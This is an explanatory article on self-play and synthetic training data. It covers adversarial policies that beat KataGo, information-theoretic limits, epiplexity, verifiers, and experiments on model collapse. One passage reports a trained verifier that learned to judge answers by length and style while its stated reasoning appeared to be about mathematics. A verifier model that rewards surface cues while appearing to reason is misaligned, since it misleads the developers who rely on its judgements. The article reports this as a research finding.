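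Self-play also provides an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner. The games stay difficult but winnable without anyone having to supply harder ones. A theorem or programming task has a fixed difficulty, so a model that has mastered one needs a harder one to keep improving. Researchers have tried to provide such problems by having language models write their own.

A computer can play Go games very quickly. The longer AlphaGo Zero run included 29 million games, which would take a person playing a thousand games a year 29,000 years. Checking a formal proof or testing a short computer program is also quick, although a large software system can take hours to test. A language model can write a business plan in seconds, but finding out whether the plan works could take years and cost money.

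### The ring that beats KataGo

In self-play, the opponent is always equally strong, but it may also have the same weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

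The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the computer version of the scoring rules, the game then ended before KataGo had secured territory that looked safely its own. These wins are weak evidence about how well KataGo understands Go, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

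The next adversary, trained with about 14 percent of the computing power that went into KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 97.3 percent. At 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but that search relies on the same network that evaluates the ring incorrectly.

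The adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. People have since used the same strategy against several other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games, initially 0.08 percent, from positions in which a ring was forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training, it won 47 percent of games against a version from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind most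 language models, and trained it from scratch by self-play. New adversaries beat them all:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more such positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
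| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent came from an attack that tricks KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones. All the other attacks in the table used rings. The defences made some attacks harder. For example, the adversary that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move.

### Positions that self-play never visits

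The rules of Go already determine that a surrounded ring is lost, so KataGo didn't need any information from outside the game to avoid this mistake, only games that exposed it. In self-play, the same network chooses the moves for both sides. If it wrongly treats a ring as safe, the player who owns the ring won't defend it and the other player won't attack it. The ring survives, and the result seems to confirm that it was safe. A mistake that both players share can therefore survive self-play.

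Random exploration doesn't solve this. Suppose capturing a ring takes 20 moves that the network rates as pointless, and noise leads the program to try each of them a tenth of the time. The full sequence would then occur about once in 10²⁰ games. A person who suspects the ring is weak can attack it deliberately.

KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat, even though an idealised form of self-play leads in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. These results also contradict some researchers' expectation that strong Go players would fall into a fairly consistent order, in which a player who beats a stronger one also beats a weaker one. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play normally, but its rating doesn't measure how well it handles positions that those opponents never create.

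After the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues concluded that self-play against an identical opponent was a likely cause, though they could not rule out a more general problem with neural networks. A lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the defended programs had trained on many ring positions and still lost to variations that people find no harder. The programs learned to stop particular attacks but not the general idea that a ring can be captured, which amateurs pick up easily.

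One possible remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents, which might find such weaknesses without anyone pointing them out. However, producing varied opponents takes a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

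## Can a model's own output contain anything new?

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, concerns only one kind of novelty. It is the basis for an argument that a language model's output cannot add anything to the text the model learned from. The same theorem seems to imply that AlphaZero learned nothing, even though it started with only the rules of chess and random numbers and went on to beat one of the strongest chess programs.

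### What the data processing inequality rules out

Let W be something unknown about the world, X some data about it, and Y anything that a person or program makes from X without consulting W again. The inequality is

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. In words, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source.

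Suppose there are eight equally likely values for the number of sacks in a grain warehouse, and the warehouse's ledger narrows these to two. This reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 1, so the ledger contains 2 bits of information about the number of sacks. A model can summarise the ledger, translate it or write a thousand more pages like it, but none of this can supply the remaining bit of information.

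Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. There are two ways to add up the information that X and Y together contain about W:

I(X;W) + I(Y;W | X) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W | Y),

where the bar means "given". The term I(Y;W | X) is zero, because Y came from X alone and cannot add to it. The term I(X;W | Y) cannot be negative, so I(Y;W) cannot be larger than I(X;W). Randomness doesn't help. Sampling at a higher temperature makes a model's output more varied, but random numbers that have no connection with the warehouse contain no information about it.

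However much text a language model writes after training on the human record, that text can't contain more information about the world than the record does. If a second model trains only on that text, and a third only on the second model's output, the information can stay the same or shrink at each step, but it can't grow. The argument that synthetic data adds nothing rests on this limit, and it is correct for contingent information.

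When the data processing inequality is applied to synthetic data, the original source has to include everything that went into producing that data. A small model that trains on a larger one's output may learn a great deal, because the larger model may have been trained on more text. The inequality only rules out gaining information that was missing from both models' sources.

Mutual information also doesn't measure the work needed to extract the information. Suppose someone publishes the product of two 300-digit prime numbers. The product determines the primes, so by this measure anyone who has it already has all the information about them. But no publicly known method could find the primes on ordinary computers in a practical amount of time. A page listing them would add zero bits, yet it would give readers something they couldn't feasibly compute themselves. A proof is similar, since it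 follows from axioms that everyone already has.

Even sceptics accept this distinction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a model cannot improve itself just by imitating its own output. But they treat the inequality as a limit on the available information, and note that methods with limited computing power can differ in how much of that information they make usable.

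### Measuring what a limited learner can use

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues try to measure this usable part in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). AlphaZero is one of their motivating cases. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also short, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. Classical theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By that standard, AlphaZero's network contains very little information, because a short program produced it.

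A short program could also play chess perfectly, given unlimited time to search. A player with limited time needs something else, such as knowledge of which positions tend to be good. Finzi and colleagues argue that this knowledge is real information for such a player, and that the computation in self-play created it.

Their definition starts from the problem of describing a dataset in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, followed by the bits needed to pick out the actual dataset given those probabilities. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

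|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is an average over the datasets that the source might produce. The length of P* is the data's "epiplexity", or learnable structure. The second term, calculated for P*, is its "time-bounded entropy", the part that remains unpredictable.

For example, suppose there are three ways to describe a dataset of a million bits:

| Program | Length | Bits left to specify | Total | Within the time limit? |
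|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics | 100 | 900,000 | 900,100 | Yes |
| Many learned patterns | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 | Yes |
| The exact rule that made the data | 200 | 0 | 200 | No |

The best program that runs within the time limit contains 50,000 bits of learned patterns, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. With unlimited time, the best program would be the exact rule, and the epiplexity would fall to 200 bits. The patterns are worth learning only because the exact rule takes too long to run.

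The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, which discusses the paper, applies this idea to mathematics. A short program could try every possible string of symbols and list all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts, so the theorems contain little structure in the classical sense. But anyone with limited time would do better with a longer program that included reusable mathematical ideas.

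Computation can also create unpredictability without structure. A pseudorandom number generator might expand a secret 256-bit number into a million bits that look random. The output's classical entropy can't exceed 256 bits, because the secret number determines every bit. But if the generator is secure, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can predict the output. Its time-bounded entropy is then close to a million bits, and its epiplexity is close to zero. A model trained on this output would learn almost nothing.

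### Estimating structure from a loss curve

It isn't practical to search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Their simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the curve of training loss and its final level, where the loss is the usual penalty for each token:

Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(zᵢ)].

Here Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on token zᵢ, and P_M is the finished network.

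On random data, the loss might stay at 4 bits per token, which gives an area of zero. On very repetitive data, it might fall steadily from 4 bits to 0 over the first million tokens and then stay there, which gives an area of 2 million bits. On richer data, it might fall steadily from 4 bits to 2 over a billion tokens, which gives an area of a billion bits. The repetitive data would look best if we compared only the final loss.

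The area is a rough estimate. It is one upper limit minus another, so it is not itself a limit, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the time allowed. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, in which a "student" network trains on samples from a "teacher". This method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives smaller numbers, but the two methods ranked the datasets in the paper similarly.

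### Three rules, three kinds of data

Finzi and colleagues generated data with cellular automata to test whether computation creates learnable structure. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models of various sizes to predict the final row from the starting row.

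| Rule | Next state of each cell | Unpredictable content | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Little | Little |
| 30 | The opposite of its left neighbour if the cell or its right neighbour is on; otherwise the same as its left neighbour | The maximum | None |
| 54 | Flipped if at least one neighbour is on; otherwise unchanged | A medium amount | A lot |

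Each step of rule 15 moves the whole pattern one cell to the right and flips every cell. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the final row is the starting row shifted 48 cells to the right. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. They made no progress on rule 30 and improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training.

The three datasets took the same number of steps to compute, and each rule fits in a sentence, so neither computation nor program length explains the difference. Finzi and colleagues suggest avoiding transformations that a short, fast program could undo. That would exclude rule 15 and converting a ledger from one format to another. But rule 30 is believed to be very hard to undo, and it produced only noise, so this test can't identify good synthetic data by itself.

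In a further experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. With limited computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they grew. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning about small patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain level of computing power, models that wrote out every fourth row suddenly did better, probably because they could apply the rule itself, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. More computation can therefore reveal that data are simpler than they looked, though the researchers expect this to be uncommon with natural data.

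A model can also learn a procedure that the program that generated its data never used. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells, which a model can learn to predict, and then hid up to five of the starting cells. To predict the final row as well as possible, a model had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the row it had already seen. The program never had to do this, because it only ran the rule forwards and hid some cells. The models succeeded. As more cells were hidden, their epiplexity rose, but the computation they needed grew exponentially. The experiment illustrates the argument that predicting text can be harder than writing it.

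### Is learnable structure useful?

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whatever that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. For example, a model could learn a lot about rule 54 and still be no better at answering questions about medicine.

In their chess experiment, they trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the board first. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and the board-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the board-first models were better at judging who was ahead in a position but equally good at solving chess puzzles.

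The evidence from text is still thin. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, describe the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as largely untested. They trained small models on five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code, and compared each text's epiplexity with the resulting model's average accuracy on seven tests. The correlation was 0.88, but it is based on only five data points.

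They also trained a model, without a verifier, to generate text that raises the epiplexity of another model's training data. Training on this text improved the second model's average score on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, more than training on text from a generator without this training. The generator received no new data from the world, so if the result holds up, it is an example of computation making existing information more useful.

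*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested epiplexity on data from a range of computer programs. Models first trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better after further training (rank correlation 0.64). The amount of unpredictable content in the data was almost unrelated to performance. Epiplexity was less good at ranking programs within automated searches for better ones. In two of three searches, the final program gave better results than the program kept after the fifth round but had lower epiplexity. Epiplexity may therefore help a developer choose between broad types of data, but it is less reliable for fine adjustments.

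### What a verifier adds

The data processing inequality assumes that nothing else enters the process after X. If a verifier's judgements, S, also affect training, Li and colleagues show that the limit for the trained model Z becomes

I(Z;W) ≤ I(X;W) + I(S;W | X).

The last term is the information about W that the verifier adds to what was already in the data. For a laboratory test, this can be a new fact about the world. For a proof checker, it may be zero, because the axioms and rules of logic already determine which proofs are valid. The checker is still useful, because a model given the axioms can't reliably work out every verdict.

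Another way to measure a verifier's effect is to calculate how far it shifts the model's output. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, and let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. If g is the distribution of the answers that pass, then

g(y) = q(y) / p for accepted answers, and 0 for the rest;

Σ g(y) log₂[g(y) / q(y)] = Σ g(y) log₂(1/p) = log₂(1/p).

The left side of the second line is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If one answer in 64 passes, the divergence is 6 bits, because 64 is 2⁶. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*.

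The average number of attempts needed for each answer kept doubles with every extra bit. A shift of 6 bits takes 64 attempts, and a shift of 20 bits takes about a million. At p = 0, filtering can't help because there is nothing to keep. Language models generally give every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so p may not be exactly zero. But an answer 60 bits away would still take more than 36 years to find, on average, at a billion attempts a second.

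Training in stages can make a distant answer reachable in far fewer attempts. An answer 40 bits away would take about a trillion attempts to find in one step. Suppose three easier tasks lead up to it, and mastering each one raises the chance of success on the next to 1 in 1,024. The four stages would then take about 4,000 attempts. This count excludes the many examples that training would need at each stage, and such a sequence of tasks may not exist. Once the model passes a task every time, p is 1 and the verifier adds zero bits.

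Some verifiers score answers, which lets a developer keep the best of several. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that keeping the best of n answers shifts the model's output distribution by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For 64 answers, the limit is about 4.6 bits. Always choosing an answer from the top 1/64 of the model's outputs would shift the distribution by 6 bits, but the best of 64 attempts often falls short of that top 1/64.

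These numbers measure the size of the shift, not whether it is an improvement. A filter that kept only answers beginning with a certain letter would also add 6 bits if one answer in 64 passed. Filtering also doesn't change the relative odds of the answers that pass. If a valid but clumsy proof was 100 times as likely as a valid, elegant one before filtering, it is still 100 times as likely afterwards.

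Training on the accepted answers may not capture the whole shift either, because a model working with a verifier can sometimes do things that no efficient model could learn to do alone. Kim and colleagues consider a model that writes logic puzzles followed by proposed solutions, and a verifier that keeps only the pairs in which the solution works. To produce exactly these pairs without a verifier, a model would have to write only solvable puzzles, so it would in effect have to recognise whether a puzzle has a solution before writing the solution. They prove that no efficient model can do this in general, assuming the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP.

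A verifier that is a trained model may select for the wrong thing. Li and colleagues trained one to judge whether solutions in mathematics, code and logic were correct. By accident, all the correct examples came from a model that wrote long answers and all the incorrect ones from a model that wrote short answers. The verifier learned to recognise length and style, though its written reasoning still appeared to be about mathematics. Mixing the sources of the correct and incorrect examples fixed the problem.

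In another case, Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each time, until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the answers had not changed. They see this as an example of the data processing inequality. The inequality explains why the judge could not gain information from its own verdicts, but not why it became stricter.

### Three sources of something new

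Anything new in a model's output has to come from computation, selection by a verifier, or contact with the world. In the warehouse, computation could show that deliveries over thirty years dropped every third winter, which no clerk had noticed. A model could also propose a thousand formulas for predicting deliveries, and a verifier could select those that matched ledger pages the model had not seen. Only contact with the world could reveal how many sacks the rats had eaten, because the ledgers don't record it.

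Selection overlaps with the other two sources, since a proof checker only computes while a laboratory test measures something. A verifier's contribution therefore depends on what it has access to. For example, a verifier that only reads the ledgers can't confirm a claim about the rats.

Zenil and colleagues point out that a program could read instruments, run experiments and revise its conclusions with little human help. Its reports would be synthetic data, since no person wrote them, but they could contain facts that people had never recorded.

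## What happens when models train on unchecked text from models?

The data processing inequality implies that a model trained only on unchecked text from an earlier model can't have more information about the world than the earlier one, but it doesn't determine how much information is lost. In experiments where researchers discarded the original text and repeated the process, the models got worse, an effect called model collapse. Experiments that kept the original text mostly avoided it.

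### Collapse in a normal distribution

Collapse can happen even when the model is just a normal distribution, the bell curve. Suppose we draw n samples from one and calculate their mean and their variance, which measures how spread out they are. These two numbers define a new normal distribution. We then draw n samples from that one, fit another distribution to them, and repeat.

Each fit is slightly too narrow on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean x̄ than to the true mean. If σ² is the variance of the distribution that produced the samples, the expected variance of the fit is

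E[(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²] = (1 − 1/n) σ².

After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With n = 100, about 37 percent is left after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but the distribution's variance still goes to zero with probability 1, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The average variance over many runs stays at its original value only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. Changes in variance multiply, so a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original variance. In a typical run with n = 100, only about 36 percent remains after 100 rounds.

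Larger samples slow the shrinkage. If the sample size starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected variance never falls below about 98 percent of its original value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data each round needs to prevent collapse.

Rare cases vanish first because a sample can miss them. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 at the grain warehouse is buckwheat, and each round produces records of 1,000 deliveries. The chance that a round contains no buckwheat is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A model that copied the frequencies in those records would give buckwheat a probability of zero, so buckwheat could never reappear. A grain that made up one delivery in 100 would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of vanishing in any one round.

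Language models usually give even unlikely tokens a small probability, so rare cases don't vanish this abruptly. But developers often generate text at a low temperature or exclude the least likely tokens, which removes rare cases faster.

### The experiment in Nature

A July 2024 Nature paper by Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known. They started with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the resulting model each 64-token block of the articles and had it generate the next 64 tokens. They trained the next model on these continuations and continued the process for nine generations.

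The researchers tested each generation on real Wikipedia text by measuring perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When later generations trained without any original text, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. OPT-125m had scored 115 before training on any of the articles, so the later generations were still learning a lot from generated text. In a variant where each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

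The paper's best-known example looks much worse than these averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so even a perfect model would have produced too little rare text. Later generations of models also accumulated errors, writing some passages that the first model would almost never have produced.

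### Adding to the original text instead of replacing it

New web pages don't usually delete old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data with adding to it. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original, and a fresh model trained either on the new set alone or on everything so far. The table shows the average training penalty per token on original stories kept aside for testing, where lower is better:

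| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, adding | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| 9 million parameters, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

The small improvement from adding stories probably came from longer training. In a test with a fifth of the original stories, three rounds of added stories lowered the penalty from 2.56 to 2.28, but training three times on the original stories lowered it to 1.99. The "original" stories were also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them. Keeping them mattered because they were the data the models were trying to match.

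Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, a simple method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If E₁ is the error after the first round, the expected error after k rounds is

replacing the data: k × E₁;

adding to the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × E₁ < 1.65 × E₁.

After 100 rounds, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while adding to it multiplies the error by about 1.6, even though the original data then make up only 1 percent of the total. Adding works better because the data from round i make up only 1/i of the dataset at that point, so their random errors affect the fit 1/i as much and the squared error 1/i² as much. If the dataset grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, and is multiplied by about 5.2 after 100 rounds.

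### Why 1 percent of synthetic data might matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that even 1 percent of synthetic data can cause collapse. This seems to contradict the previous result, but they were asking whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows. They studied a single round of training, with a fixed share p of synthetic examples. These examples follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how wrong it is. For linear regression with d inputs, n examples and random noise of variance σ², the error is approximately

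σ²d/n + p²c².

More data reduces the first term but not the second. Suppose d = 100 and σ² and c² are both 1. With 1 percent synthetic data, the second term is 0.0001, and the model needs a million examples before the first term is that small. With 50 percent, the second term is 0.25, and the first term falls to that level at 400 examples. So even 1 percent synthetic data sets a limit, but the limit may not matter until the dataset is very large.

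Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter language model on children's stories. Synthetic stories slowed its improvement as the dataset grew. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that error keeps growing from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that more data stops helping. Their results are compatible. Adding synthetic data keeps the error below 1.65 × E₁ but never brings it below E₁, however large the dataset becomes, so this outcome counts as collapse only under the second definition.

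King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse. Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools* reports that the researchers tested this on statistical models simpler than a full AI system, so this claim, too, is easy to misread.

The normal distribution shows how a single data point could have this effect. If one of the 100 samples in each round is newly drawn from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about two-thirds of its original value instead of falling to zero. This prevents collapse, but the mean of the fit is still typically off by more than half a standard deviation.

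### A proposed remedy

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test of collapse in *ForTIFAI*. They trained models with about a billion parameters in six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text and they added a new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100 percent to about a sixth.

The scores of one of Meta's Llama models fell from 63.1 to 52.0 percent on a common-sense test and from 76.3 to 72.1 percent on grammar. Its recall of facts from the training text rose from 63.6 to 68.7 percent, probably because it had by then trained on six batches of human text instead of one. This set-up is harsher than the web in one respect, because the model's regenerated version replaces every original human text after a single stage.

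The proposed remedy is to skip any token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9, because a model tends to be most confident about text it wrote. This raised the final common-sense score from 52.0 to 54.2 percent. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports that the method lets models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data, as does the paper's abstract. But that figure comes from a single comparison of how long one model took to fall below 75 percent on questions about its first batch of text.

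### Does training on one's own output always narrow it?

In theory, a language model that trains on exact random samples of its own output has no average tendency to change, just as AlphaGo Zero's network would have had none without search and game results. If p(y) is the probability it gives to text y, and ∇ is the rate of change as its parameters change, the average push from training is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

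because the probabilities always add up to 1. The fitted normal distribution narrows anyway because each round matches a limited sample as closely as possible, including its accidents.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent. But the model became more confident, and the accuracy of its most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent.

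Sumit and colleagues traced most of the growing confidence to training twice on each answer, and the rest to excluding unlikely tokens when generating answers. When they trained once on each answer and excluded no tokens, the answers remained about as varied as at the start. They ran this version only once, but the result agrees with the theory.

Keeping only the answers a model is most confident about may not help. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that such a filter can prevent collapse under their assumptions. But in a single test by Sumit and colleagues, keeping the more confident half of the answers made overconfidence worse.

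### Gains from unprompted text

A model can sometimes improve by training on its own unchecked text. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-0.5B only the marker that begins a document and let it write freely. They then trained it on about 5 million tokens of this text 40 times, with very small changes to the parameters.

The model made lasting gains on tests of science and common sense, and it improved modestly at writing code. On school mathematics problems, training on text generated at a temperature of 1.25 produced a sharp early gain that mostly faded. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection didn't produce the gains in mathematics and code, so extra training alone can't explain them.

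The method worked less well for Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B. The model improved slightly on some multiple-choice tests but not in mathematics, and it became worse at code. The small Qwen model benefited most from its own text, followed by text from a larger model in the same series. Text from a newer and more capable Qwen model helped less, and text from LLaMA helped least.

Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that this training brings out abilities the model already has, and that text from a similar model does this best. They didn't measure how the different texts changed the models' parameters, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

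The models can also lose information. In a similar experiment with Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores on several tests rose by a point or two, but the number of passages the model could reproduce word for word from its original training text fell from about 540 to 34. This may be good for privacy, but the model cannot recover the exact wording by reasoning, because the passages could have been worded differently.

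### Deliberate use and a changing web

Developers who use synthetic data deliberately can avoid the conditions that produce the worst collapse. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* points out that they usually keep the human text and fill gaps with filtered synthetic text. The main version of the Nature experiment did none of this, so it is weak evidence on whether such data helps. Keeping human text is not a complete safeguard, though. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found collapse-like losses after one round of training on mixtures that included textbook-style synthetic text, but not with rephrased web pages. A filter that favours typical text can also narrow the range of the data.

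The web is closer to the experiments that added data, because many old pages survive and archives preserve copies of others. People also choose and edit much of the model text they publish, and none of the collapse experiments above included this kind of human selection. In a 2025 study cited in ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk*, the marketing software company Ahrefs classified 2.5 percent of 900,000 web pages as purely AI-generated and 71.7 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing. Pablo Villalobos, who led Epoch AI's study of the human record, told Transformer that the filters developers already use against spam should also remove low-quality AI text.

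A growing share of model text could still make the web less useful for training. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, if the quality of the synthetic text stays the same, raising its share from a tenth to a third multiplies the error that more data cannot remove by about 11. The risk is greatest for rare facts about recent events. An archive from 2021 can preserve older facts, but not those about a flood in a small town in 2026. If only two residents describe the flood and a thousand generated pages repeat a short news summary, a developer who samples pages about the flood may miss both accounts.

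## What does rewritten and textbook-style text add to pretraining?

Rewritten text helps a model learn more from human-written pages, and it usually works best when mixed with the original pages. Each rewritten text stays close to a human source, unlike the free continuations in the best-known model collapse experiment. It is hard to tell where the improvement comes from, because the rewriting model has often trained on far more text than the model that learns from its output.

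### Rephrasing, textbooks and connections

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, 2024) used a model to paraphrase web pages in styles such as "like Wikipedia" or as questions and answers. For example, a model could turn the forum post "swapped the 20mm seal for a 22 and the pump finally quit leaking" into the question "Which seal stopped the leak?" and the answer "A 22 mm seal." Adding the paraphrases to a noisy collection of web text made pretraining about three times as fast.

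A developer can also ask a model for a textbook chapter, such as an introduction to siphons with two exercises, or for new versions of existing exercises. In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA started from 88,600 science and mathematics questions and had a model write similar, harder and different ones. For example, if the original question is how long a pump takes to fill a 600-litre tank at 20 litres a minute, a harder version could add a leak of 5 litres a minute, which changes the answer from 30 minutes to 40.

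Small collections of documents need more than this, because models learn facts inefficiently. A model may have to see a fact in hundreds of different forms to learn it. Even after learning that the mayor of Harrow is Ada Finch, it may be unable to say who Ada Finch is. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) designed EntiGraph for this problem in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. A model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how pairs and triples of them are related.

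Suppose one chapter of a town history says that Finch owned the mill from 1860 to 1880, and another says that a flood destroyed the mill in 1871. A passage about Finch and the flood could state that Finch lost the mill in the flood, even if the book never connects the two facts. A document with 20 such subjects has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to write about, so a short book can be the source of a lot of text.

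OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo used this method to turn 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens. After training on them, Meta's Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2 percent of multiple-choice questions about the documents from memory, up from 39.5 percent. This was 80 percent of the improvement from letting the model consult the documents. Repeatedly rephrasing the documents worked much less well, and further rephrasings soon added little.

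### How much synthetic text, and what kind?

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. It measures their loss, a measure of prediction error, on a range of human-written text. Models trained only on rephrased web pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web pages, and models trained only on textbook-style text did notably worse. But with large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

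The researchers summarised their results with the formula

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that remains however large the model and dataset become, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The estimated floor was lower for every mixture of web and synthetic text than for web text alone.

If a mixture has a lower loss floor than web text, how many "times faster" a model learns from it depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose that, for a model of a certain size, the loss is 3 + 1/√D on web text and 2.9 + 1/√D on the mixture, with D in billions of tokens. With 25 billion tokens of the mixture, the model reaches a loss of 3.1, which would take 100 billion tokens of web text, or 4 times as many. With 64 billion tokens of the mixture, it reaches 3.025, which would take 1,600 billion tokens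 of web text, or 25 times as many.

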